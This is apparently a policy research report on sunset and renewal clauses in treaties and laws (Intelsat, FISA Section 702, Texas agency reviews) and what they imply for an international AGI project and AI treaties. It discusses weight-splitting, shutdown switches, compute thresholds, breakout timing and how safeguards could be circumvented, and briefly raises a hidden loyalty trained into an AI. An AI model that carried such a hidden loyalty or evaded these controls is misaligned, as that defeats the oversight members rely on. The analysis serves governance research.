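| | Intelsat's interim terms (1964) | Intelsat's definitive terms (1973) | Draft AGI treaty (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
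| US share of votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Rule for major decisions | Largest member plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | In the Assembly, two thirds of the states voting | Two thirds of the votes |
| Who does the work | COMSAT as manager | The organisation, after a transition to 1979 | One or more companies under contract |
| Date for lasting terms | 1 January 1970, as an aim | None needed | Five years after AGI or 2045 |
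| If the talks run late | Interim terms continue | Does not arise | Not stated |

The omission in the last row is serious because either default favours the US. If the interim terms continue, the US keeps its 52 per cent and can wait. If they lapse, the project loses its legal owner while half of its computing power is in the US, and the American government is most likely to take that owner's place. The draft also leaves out the other protection that Intelsat's members had, which was a set of minimum terms for the definitive agreement.

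These notes come from research that MacAskill does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

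### A leader that needs nobody

A leading state has a selfish reason to keep its promise to renegotiate as long as losing its partners would hurt it more than sharing control. With Intelsat, losing partners would have hurt the United States badly, because a satellite is of little use without ground stations in other countries, while sharing control did it little harm. AGI could change both conditions. *AGI and World Government* describes a project that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm its rivals without a fight. The state leading such a project would hardly need partners, and it would give up far more by sharing control than the United States did with Intelsat.

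The timing is also less favorable than Intelsat's. The US renegotiated Intelsat while its lead was shrinking. The draft treaty schedules renegotiation for up to five years after AGI, when, by Forethought's own reasoning, the US lead could be at its greatest. The treaty's definition of AGI delays the date further, because the five years start only when AI can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. AI might take over most AI research well before then. Forethought (2025) concedes that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows.

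The same report has a partial answer, which is that the US depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. An ally could threaten to cut off supplies if the US refused to renegotiate. But the threat loses its force once the US has enough chips, as Forethought also points out, or can make its own. The threat would work much better in the years before AGI than five years after.

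The usefulness of the end date depends largely on how fast the leading project pulls ahead. If progress after AGI is gradual, rivals and allies will still be strong enough in year five to insist on new terms, but the project is also less likely to become a world government, so the members have less need of the end date. If progress is very fast, they need the end date badly but probably can't enforce it. MacAskill increasingly doubts that takeoff will be fast. If he is right, the clause is more workable but less important. It is most useful if the project gains a large but not overwhelming lead over several years.

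### Split weights, shutdown switches and two-thirds votes

MacAskill clearly sees the danger that the US could simply take over, because he proposes several safeguards against it.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, including what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty. With 52 per cent, the US would need nearly 15 points more, almost exactly the combined share of the other eight founders. The US therefore can't rewrite the rules alone, but it can block any new ones, including the definitive arrangements.

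The US could have an even larger share of the vote. The draft sets aside 23 per cent of the shares for later buyers, and any shares bought by companies carry no votes. If unsold and company-held shares don't count towards the total, the US would start with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a second rule that would prevent this by requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but his draft treaty leaves it out. Anyone who develops the draft should restore this rule, since it does more to restrain the US than the vote shares do.

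A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. The project would encrypt them and give each founding member a part, so that unlocking them takes six of the nine members. Cryptographers have known how to split a secret like this since the 1970s. But a model has to be decrypted to be used. With ordinary hardware, every data centre that ran it would hold a working copy in memory, and half of those data centres would be in the US. The contractor would also have had the complete weights during training. Splitting is therefore much better at preventing the theft of stored weights than at keeping whoever runs the model from copying them.

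The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that disable the data centres. If any leader could use a switch alone, each would have something like a veto over the project's continued existence and a real threat to bring to the renegotiation, which would make up for much of what the duration clause lacks. But the host government controls the building, and could disconnect the switch or move the weights before anyone used the switch. The threat would also weaken with time. After five years, hospitals, banks and power grids in all nine countries might depend on the system, and a government that shut it down would hurt its own people.

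MacAskill thinks the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for this" anyway. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each member owns a fixed part of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each member's part matched its share, the US would still have 52 per cent of the original chips after all the others destroyed theirs. A project with about half its chips might still be far ahead of everyone else.

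As another safeguard, the draft's rules for the AI's values should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This might hold up better against a very capable system because it works through the system itself. An AI that refused to help a member break the treaty would be a much bigger obstacle than a switch. But the members would have to be sure that nobody had trained a hidden loyalty into it or would retrain it later, and current methods for checking this are imperfect.

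Together these measures would make a takeover slower and more visible. They would work best early, while the members could still respond, and none of them would force the US to agree to new terms.

### Meeting before the lead opens up

Another of MacAskill's proposals has better timing. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a plan in which governments would agree in advance on capability thresholds. When AI crossed them, the US would pause frontier development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties on the issues that the coming changes made urgent. This is an event-triggered review, and an expert panel would decide when the trigger had been met. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far more powerful than all the others, so that ordinary threats, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, still work.

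That fixes the main fault in the five-year clause, but it leaves little time to negotiate. Intelsat's members had only to agree on how to divide up a telephone network, yet they needed 27 months from the opening of their first conference to agree on a text and another 21 to bring it into force. MacAskill's convention would have one month to cover subjects including the control of AI, new weapons and resources in space. He hopes governments would do most of the drafting beforehand and could extend the pause if necessary.

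Intelsat's experience suggests combining the two ideas. An AI project's founding treaty could start the renegotiation at the earlier threshold and keep the interim terms, including their limits on the project, in force until the members finish. The members would then bargain while the US still needed their chips, much as the Europeans in 1969 bargained while the US still needed their ground stations. The project would also have to stay paused, or at least move slowly, during the talks. Otherwise the US could wait, as Article XV allowed it to do in 1970, and this time its position would improve with every month of delay.

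## Sunset clauses in national law: US surveillance powers and agency reviews

National legislatures regularly vote on expiring laws, whereas Intelsat's members renegotiated their founding terms only once, so national law provides a much longer record of how end dates work. Congress has put end dates on surveillance powers since 2001, and Texas has put them on most of its state agencies since 1977.

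### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. Under the rest of FISA, the government generally needs a court order for each target, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead submit a certification with their rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, approves these rules for up to a year at a time but does not approve the individual targets. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

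The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect what Americans write or say to a foreign target. The FBI can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics have tried for almost two decades to require one. As FBI director, Christopher Wray objected that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

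Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and has set a new one at every renewal.

| Date of law | New end date | Changes to the power |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created it |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Required court-approved search rules; made the FBI get a court order to read search results in some criminal cases |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None |
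| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tightened FBI searches, but widened what the government may collect and from whom |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

Congress has generally changed the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Since 2024, FBI agents have needed approval from a supervisor or a lawyer to search Section 702 data for information about an American, and from the deputy director if that person is a politician or a journalist. With some exceptions, the FBI may not search the data solely to find evidence of a crime. The government also lost the option of collecting messages that merely mention a target.

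The government also used the deadline to expand its powers. The 2024 act let it demand help from a wider range of companies, added drug trafficking to the subjects it may collect on, and allowed it to check foreign travellers against the data. A proposed warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie.

FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 act can't account for the whole drop, because it partly codified approval procedures the FBI already had. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to adopt them, as may a 2022 court opinion describing extensive improper searches. Supporters and critics still disagree about how to interpret the numbers, according to CyberScoop's *The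 surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026).

### How renewal failed in 2026

President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. In mid-April the House voted down both that and a five-year renewal, and Congress extended the law for ten days (McDaniel, 2026, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. A group of House Republicans wanted a ban on a central bank digital currency, and the bill included one. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, refused to support that version, and it failed the next day.

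Congress then extended the surveillance powers for six weeks. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, agreed to this in return for a promise from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. They would press the government to publish a secret court opinion of 17 March within 15 days, so that senators could read it before the next vote (Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026)). The government had still not published the court's order by early December. Like the non-nuclear states in 1995, Wyden gave up his leverage first and relied on a promise, though the committee leaders who made his did not control the document.

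In early June, both parties' leaders on the committee seemed to support a three-year extension. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred several people Trump regarded as enemies to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats said they would rather let the law lapse. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the renewal, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Seven Republicans also voted against it, mostly because they wanted more privacy protection. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and the next day Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

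The Democrats' demand had some connection to surveillance. The director of national intelligence signs the certifications and oversees the agencies that use the data, so it was reasonable to ask who the director would be. If the law had been permanent, Democrats would have had no vote to withhold. Within hours of the House vote, Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, although he had already said that Pulte would not stay for good.

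On 17 June, Trump wrote that he would not approve the renewal without the SAVE America Act, an unrelated bill on voter identification and election rules. Thune had already said that the Senate did not have the votes to pass that bill. Roll Call's *Trump upends Senate path on surveillance authority* (2026) reports that, in the same post, Trump cancelled Clayton's confirmation hearing until the Senate approved his choice for Clayton's old job. Trump was now delaying the return of a power that his own administration had been requesting all spring.

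People can block the renewal of a good body even if they don't dislike it, a drawback of end dates that the expiry model above barely covers. When a renewal matters to enough people, anyone whose consent it needs can ask for something in return, and three different groups did so within two months. Each short extension also meant that the next chance to do this came sooner.

### Surveillance after the end date

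The surveillance continued after the law lapsed on 12 June. Under the 2008 act's run-off provision, any order, authorisation or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The court had approved a one-year certification on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting information until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse.

During the run-off, the safeguards continue along with the power to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court keeps its oversight, the old rules still apply to the old orders, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Extending only the power to collect would have been much worse than either renewal or expiry.

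Many members of Congress had talked as if the programme would shut down. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that nobody had tested the run-off in court and asked why Congress should "roll the dice" (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). But a court had ruled on very similar wording. When the law that preceded Section 702 expired in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it, and the surveillance court held that the directive was still valid. Congress later strengthened the wording, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, so it had an interest in reassuring people, but the Congressional Research Service gives much the same account of the 2008 ruling.

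A company could still challenge a directive, and even a short interruption might matter. In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could so easily remove.

Members lost interest in the renewal once they saw that collection was continuing. It had dominated debate in June, but by mid-July the House was waiting for the Senate, and the House Democratic leader had not discussed it with the White House since the lapse. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) quotes one Republican as saying, "It's not really dark." The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, but his hearing had gone badly with Democrats, and the confirmation did not bring a renewal.

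A run-off provision therefore protects everyone from a sudden stop, which would have helped New START's inspections, but it is hard to provide that protection without also removing the pressure a deadline creates. Because the deadline that matters is now the end of the run-off, supporters of surveillance could no longer threaten a blackout to get a renewal without changes, and reformers could no longer use the fear of one to get a warrant rule.

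The government also has some control over how long the run-off lasts. If the court approves a certification the day before the law ends, surveillance can continue for almost another year. In 2024 the court reportedly approved one on 5 April, two weeks before the end date. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that this let a secret court extend the programme even if Congress refused to. The two-year law of April 2024 has therefore authorised nearly three years of surveillance, and the two short extensions in April 2026 did not change the date when collection must stop. Drafters could avoid this by fixing the length of the run-off in the law.

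If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the government will generally have to go back to seeking a court order for each target. It could not do that for anywhere near 350,000 people, many of whom are probably not agents of a foreign power. Even then, the government might collect the intelligence by other means. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

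### Which Congress gets to decide

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress convenes in January, about ten weeks before the certification expires. Both sides expect it to be more willing to require warrants. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before January because next year's version would be "a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress extended Section 702 this way in December 2023.

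The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA have also written to Congress asking it to restore the law, warning that delay endangers lives. On 12 November, 27 groups signed a letter against using the defence bill to restore it (Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026)). Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. The defence bill's negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and Section 702 was still lapsed in early December.

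If the June deadline had been hard, the old Congress would have had to decide, probably in a hurry. The run-off delayed the decision until after voters had chosen a new Congress. That timing was accidental, but whoever sets an end date also determines, knowingly or not, which officeholders will decide on renewal.

### Agency reviews in Texas

In 1976 Colorado became the first state to put end dates on its agencies, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s. Supporters hoped that agencies would have to justify their existence every few years, and that legislators would close the ones that couldn't.

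The Texas version is the best known. The Sunset Advisory Commission has five state senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It reviews about 130 agencies, most of them once every 12 years, which comes to between 20 and 30 in each two-year legislative cycle. A review goes through these steps:

1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff spend several months studying the agency and publish recommendations, starting with whether the state still needs it.
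3. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on what to recommend.
4. The legislature considers a bill that continues the agency, usually with changes.

If no bill passes, the law abolishes the agency, which then has up to a year to wind up its business. The commission also reviews a few bodies that do not face abolition, such as the river authorities.

By the commission's count, the Texas legislature has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 more into others. With at least 20 reviews in each cycle, fewer than one in ten has ended in abolition. Reform is much more common, and since 2001 the legislature has adopted around 80 per cent of the changes the commission recommended to it. The end date serves mainly to get a reform bill onto the legislature's agenda.

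Sunset review in Texas has also threatened agencies whose work few people wanted to end. In 2017 the legislature's regular session ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four other boards. Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had used the stalled bill to force a special session on two of his priorities, property tax limits and a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature then extended the boards for two years, and the bathroom bill failed. In 2019 legislators could not agree on whether to move the regulation of plumbers to another agency, so they passed no law to continue the plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept it running with emergency powers still in force from Hurricane Harvey two years earlier.

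Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of state sunset laws, found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies, most of them small. Members of the profession that a board regulated usually turned up to defend it, and hardly anyone else attended. Texas probably did better because it pays a permanent staff to do the reviews and gives senior legislators seats on the commission, so some influential legislators have read the report before the vote.

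### Information, lobbying and habit

The law professor Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for end dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that a legislature that has to act before it understands a problem can pass a temporary law and decide again once it has seen the results. The executive usually knows more than legislators about how a law is working, and it has a reason to share that information if it needs their votes to keep the law. Gersen also pointed out that a temporary law is easier to pass, but its supporters have to win again later to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless it is repealed.

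Texas's agency reviews fit Gersen's argument about information fairly well, but Section 702 fits it only in part. Congress has obtained annual counts of FBI searches, but after 18 years it still has no estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies collect. An independent oversight board recommended in 2023 that Congress require one, but the 2024 act did not. A deadline gives legislators a chance to demand information, but they have to be willing to refuse renewal if they don't get it.

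Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, is more sceptical. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argued that every expiring law gives interest groups a new reason to lobby and politicians a new chance to collect their support. Her main evidence comes from the tax code. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Few people seriously expected Congress to abandon the credit, so people learned little from most of the deadlines, but companies still had to keep asking for extensions. In 2026 the people making demands over Section 702 were mostly politicians rather than companies. An expiring limit on AI would attract demands from both, since the companies it restrained would stand to gain or lose a great deal of money with each vote.

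Unlike Kysar, who worries that renewals are too expensive, John Ip worries that they can be too easy. In *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), Ip examined emergency laws that legislatures had passed as temporary measures and found that renewal often became routine. The standard example is Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which Parliament passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, originally for six months. Parliament kept the act or its successors in force for more than 25 years, then replaced them with a permanent law.

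Congress first renewed Section 702 in 2012, without changes. Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents that showed how the agency used it, and every long renewal since then has included changes. The leaks also revealed that the government was using a section of the 2001 Patriot Act, which had its own end date, to collect the phone records of most Americans. That section lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress restored it only after banning bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and an attempt to revive it failed that spring after Trump threatened a veto. The end dates had little effect on either power before 2013, but became useful to critics once the public learned how the government was using those powers.

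Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), recommends designing some laws as experiments. An experimental law states its goals, applies for a fixed period and often only to some people or places, and requires an evaluation before the legislature decides what to do next. Ranchordás considers this especially suitable for new technologies, whose effects legislators can't foresee. Section 702 has an end date but no agreed test of success, which is partly why its supporters and critics could interpret the same search figures in opposite ways. Limits on the most dangerous AI systems would be harder to test by experiment, because exempting some developers for comparison might defeat the purpose of the limits.

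### End dates in AI bills

American legislators have started putting end dates in AI bills too. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

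This combines a sunset clause with something like Intelsat's duty to prepare lasting terms. The order is sensible, because Congress would have the plan about six years before it needed to vote on renewal. But the duty is only to propose a plan, so if Congress ignored the plan and then failed to renew the programme, the testing would end by default, however dangerous the systems had become. Seven years is also a long time to wait for the first compulsory decision, given that GPT-3 did not exist seven years ago.

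Some legislators have also proposed temporary limits on regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the measure by cutting the term to five years, much as a shorter term had made coffee quotas easier to accept. The deal collapsed, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to one. The shorter term gave states that objected little reason to change their minds, because five years could easily cover the period when the rules mattered most.

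California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a scheduled review instead of an end date. From 2027, a state department must consider every year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which determines which models count as frontier models, is likely to go out of date first. If the legislature ignores the department's advice, the whole law stays in force, including the old threshold.

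## What the cases share, and what they imply for an AI authority

The California law and the federal AI bill differ in what happens if legislators do nothing. So do the treaties, mandates and laws below.

| Case | Term | If nobody agreed | Who could block renewal | Before the date | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | To the end of 1936 | Washington limits continued; most London limits ended | Any party could end the Washington Treaty by notice | Japan and Britain designed battleships | Both started building them in 1937 |
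| SALT I and START I | 5 and 15 years | Limits ended | Either government | Talks on a successor were well advanced | Neither side rushed past the old limits |
| New START | 10 years, plus one extension of 5 | Limits ended | Either government | Verification stopped; Congress paid to reopen missile tubes | No public increase in ten months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then one vote | Unclear | Enough parties to deny a majority | More states joined; nuclear powers made promises | Permanent treaty, most promises unkept |
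| Iran deal | 5 to 25 years, in stages | Limits ended, as did the power to restore sanctions | Any permanent member of the Security Council | The US left; Europeans restored sanctions just in time | Inspectors still shut out of the bombed sites |
| UN monitors for Syria and North Korea | Usually a year | Mandate ended | Any permanent member | Russia demanded changes | Russia vetoed both; others took over some of the work |
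| UN internet forum and cyber groups | Up to 10 years | Mandate ended | A majority of the General Assembly | Critics asked for reforms | Permanent bodies |
| Intelsat | Interim, with 1970 as a target | Interim terms continued | In practice, the US | Members negotiated from 1969 | The US gave up its majority in 1973 |
| Section 702 | Mostly 2 to 6 years | Power ended, but existing orders ran on | Either chamber of Congress, or the president | The FBI tightened searches; politicians made unrelated demands | Lapsed in June 2026; collection continues |
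| Texas agencies | Usually 12 years | Agency closed within a year | Either chamber | Staff proposed changes | Most continued, with reforms |

### What the dates achieved

End dates were most useful for correcting problems in Texas and, after Edward Snowden's leaks, in the law on Section 702. They also helped coffee exporters adjust their quotas and opened the UN's cyber talks to every member state. Legislators in Austin and Washington had an advantage that treaty members often lack, because the agencies they reviewed had no vote on renewal. The FBI, for example, could lobby for Section 702 but could not vote against limits on its own searches.

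On the Security Council, Russia voted on whether to renew the mandate of investigators who might blame its ally, and later that of a panel that had reported on Russia itself. Japan could end the limits on its own navy by sending a letter. The states an AI authority oversees would probably have similar power over its renewal, since those with the biggest AI industries would be both its main subjects and its most powerful members. National law provides the best evidence that end dates work, but that evidence may not apply well to an international body whose subjects help decide whether it continues.

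A deadline also achieved little unless somebody had a correction ready. Texas pays staff to draft corrections, but Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in 2012, when the public knew little about how intelligence agencies were using it.

The naval powers' preparations before 1937 are the clearest example of states getting ready for limits to lapse, and the American work on missile tubes is a much smaller one. Both were legal. The naval powers and the two nuclear powers mostly kept to the limits while they prepared for them to end, although critics of end dates often worry about cheating.

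Making renewal depend on some other demand was more common than preparation. Trump held up the renewal of Section 702 to get a voting bill, and a Texas politician held up the medical board's renewal to get a special session. This happened where one person or state could stop a renewal that others badly wanted. The Internet Governance Forum was probably too weak for anyone to use its renewal this way.

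In other cases the date made little difference. The lapses of 1977 and 2009 did not start a nuclear build-up, and North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under the same withdrawal clause before and after 1995. Intelsat had no end date, but its members achieved a bigger correction than those in almost any other case on the list. They had a duty to negotiate, and the United States needed their cooperation.

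### Did the dates cause the bad endings?

Governments may choose short terms because they already distrust each other. If so, fixed-term treaties will break down more often than permanent ones, even if the end date doesn't cause the breakdowns.

Suppose that half of all treaties are between governments that trust each other and half are between governments that don't. Whatever their duration clause, 10 per cent of treaties in the first group break down, and 50 per cent in the second. If distrustful governments choose a fixed term 80 per cent of the time and trusting ones 20 per cent of the time, then 42 per cent of fixed-term treaties will break down, compared with 18 per cent of indefinite ones. Someone who compared only those two rates would conclude that end dates more than double the risk of breakdown, although in this example they have no effect on it.

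The choice of cases also introduces bias. Historians write about the naval treaties because of the war that followed, while hardly anyone writes about a fisheries agreement that its members renewed on time. Most of the treaties in Koremenos's random sample had end dates, and few of them are famous. Because most of the cases here had end dates too, they are a poor guide to how permanent bodies behave, and two values in the expiry model remain largely guesswork: *b*, the chance of a bad body, and *r*, the chance that its supporters block repeal.

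A better test is to compare arrangements that the same governments made on the same subject. The best example is from the Security Council in 2024, when Russia could end the panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal but could not end the sanctions, which had no expiry date. Russia had asked for an end date on the sanctions too, so it is reasonable to think it would have used one. Whether each arrangement expired by default very likely decided whether it survived.

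The SALT I interim agreement and the ABM Treaty are a less clear comparison. The ABM Treaty, which was permanent, lasted longer, but Nixon and Brezhnev had chosen a short term for the limits they were less satisfied with, so the selection problem applies here too. Exit clauses also complicate the comparison, since the United States eventually used one to leave the ABM Treaty.

The default therefore seems to matter most when a hostile state has a veto but no easy exit. Russia could ignore the North Korea sanctions but could not withdraw from them. The United States or China could leave an AI treaty, so a treaty that continued by default would constrain them less, though it would force them to leave openly.

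### Getting ready to exceed AI limits

A state planning to exceed an AI limit might need much less time than Japan's navy, which took more than three years from its decision on the *Yamato* to laying the keel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which puts the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months and the quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far at about four months.

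These figures are only a rough guide to preparation time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 questions for further research, including how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI. A state also needs to buy the chips, which might take longer than putting up the building.

Other countries could probably detect a new data centre before it was running. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a site with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips usually covers a lot of ground and gives off distinctive heat, and its power lines are visible from space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme in which the United States and China would each move almost all their chips to licensed sites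 that the other's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

But a limit on training runs doesn't stop anyone from building data centres to serve customers, and a state that already has them only needs to switch the chips to training. American officials saw the same problem in 1967 with legal stocks of plutonium, though software is harder to count than plutonium. Scher and colleagues point out that a secret effort to find a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett and Scher add that projects are easy to see now because they need thousands of chips, but that this could change.

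A long pause could make a breakout faster. Under Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that chips and knowledge of forbidden software methods would pile up during the pause. A project that defected could start using all those methods at once and might have superintelligence within a week.

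A week is an extreme estimate, and MacAskill, also of Forethought, now expects more modest acceleration. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the side that starts a week late on AI might be unable to respond, so a short preparation time would make both sides more nervous. By contrast, the United States and Russia can tolerate how quickly the other could load its nuclear bombers, because each could still retaliate if the other moved first.

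A lapse would also be hard to undo. The naval powers scrapped finished ships in 1922, and a government can take warheads off a missile, but nobody can reliably recall a model once others have copied its weights, or make researchers forget a training method. In the expiry model, *Lg* would then be close to the full harm of having no limits, even if the members restored the treaty a few months later.

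A vote that puts the limits themselves at risk is also safer in year three of the treaty than in year ten, although members will know less about how the authority works. Early on, if the limits also cover data centres, a three-month lapse might be too short for anybody to build one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal broke down later, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

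### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

AI treaties often use computing power to define which training runs they limit, because inspectors can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

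If that rate continued for five years, a given amount of computing could do what had required about 7,800 times as much at the start (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776). A fixed threshold would then permit a model that had initially needed about 7,800 times the limit. Tonnage limits on battleships also became outdated, but much more slowly.

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. If the computation needed for a given performance falls sixfold a year, then after about two years and seven months developers could match the performance of today's 10^24 run with fewer than 10^22 operations, and would not need approval.

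After five years, 1.3 × 10^20 operations would be enough. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100 chips can do 10^22 operations in about a week, so they would finish this run in about two hours. Sixteen is also the most H100s that anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the draft, so the treaty would have to regulate equipment that a small company could own.

This calculation is pessimistic. Methods that save computing power in very large runs may save less in small ones. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, which would slow the rate if the ban worked. If efficiency only doubled each year, the gain after five years would be 32-fold rather than 7,800-fold, and the monitored threshold would hold for more than six and a half years. A compute limit therefore lasts much longer if the research ban holds, but inspectors would find research the hardest activity to check.

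Frequent reviews keep a threshold much more accurate. If the right level changes sixfold a year, a threshold that members correct every year is off by at most a factor of 6, while one they correct every three years is off by a factor of 216 just before the next review.

### Duration clauses in draft AI treaties

Writers of draft AI treaties disagree about duration, apart from a general wish to let states leave in an emergency.

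*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes its withdrawal clause from the nuclear treaties. Its Article XIII sets no end date.

| Draft | Duration | Notice to leave | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | No end date | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Unlimited | 12 months | Give up large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
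| Finke (2026) | 5 years, then up to 2 more | 4 months | Justify leaving by extraordinary events |

MIRI's draft allows withdrawal but makes it very unattractive. During the year of notice, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to sabotage or even military attack if others have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The notice period therefore gives the other members time to disarm the departing state, whereas Japan could use its notice period to design battleships. Enforcement is the weak point, because a state that has decided to race is unlikely to begin by giving up its chips, and the others might have to go to war to take them.

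An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must agree on any amendment to the treaty. A technical body can change the thresholds, but either country can veto its decisions. Review conferences every three years are open to everyone, but the Council does not have to adopt others' suggestions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the two countries may remain the only Council members. For every other state, this is quite close to a permanent body that it can neither change nor safely leave.

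Scher and colleagues propose this because a small council can act quickly and the need for agreement protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But requiring agreement also lets either country keep an old threshold by vetoing a new one. At sixfold a year, a two-year veto would leave the threshold out by a factor of 36.

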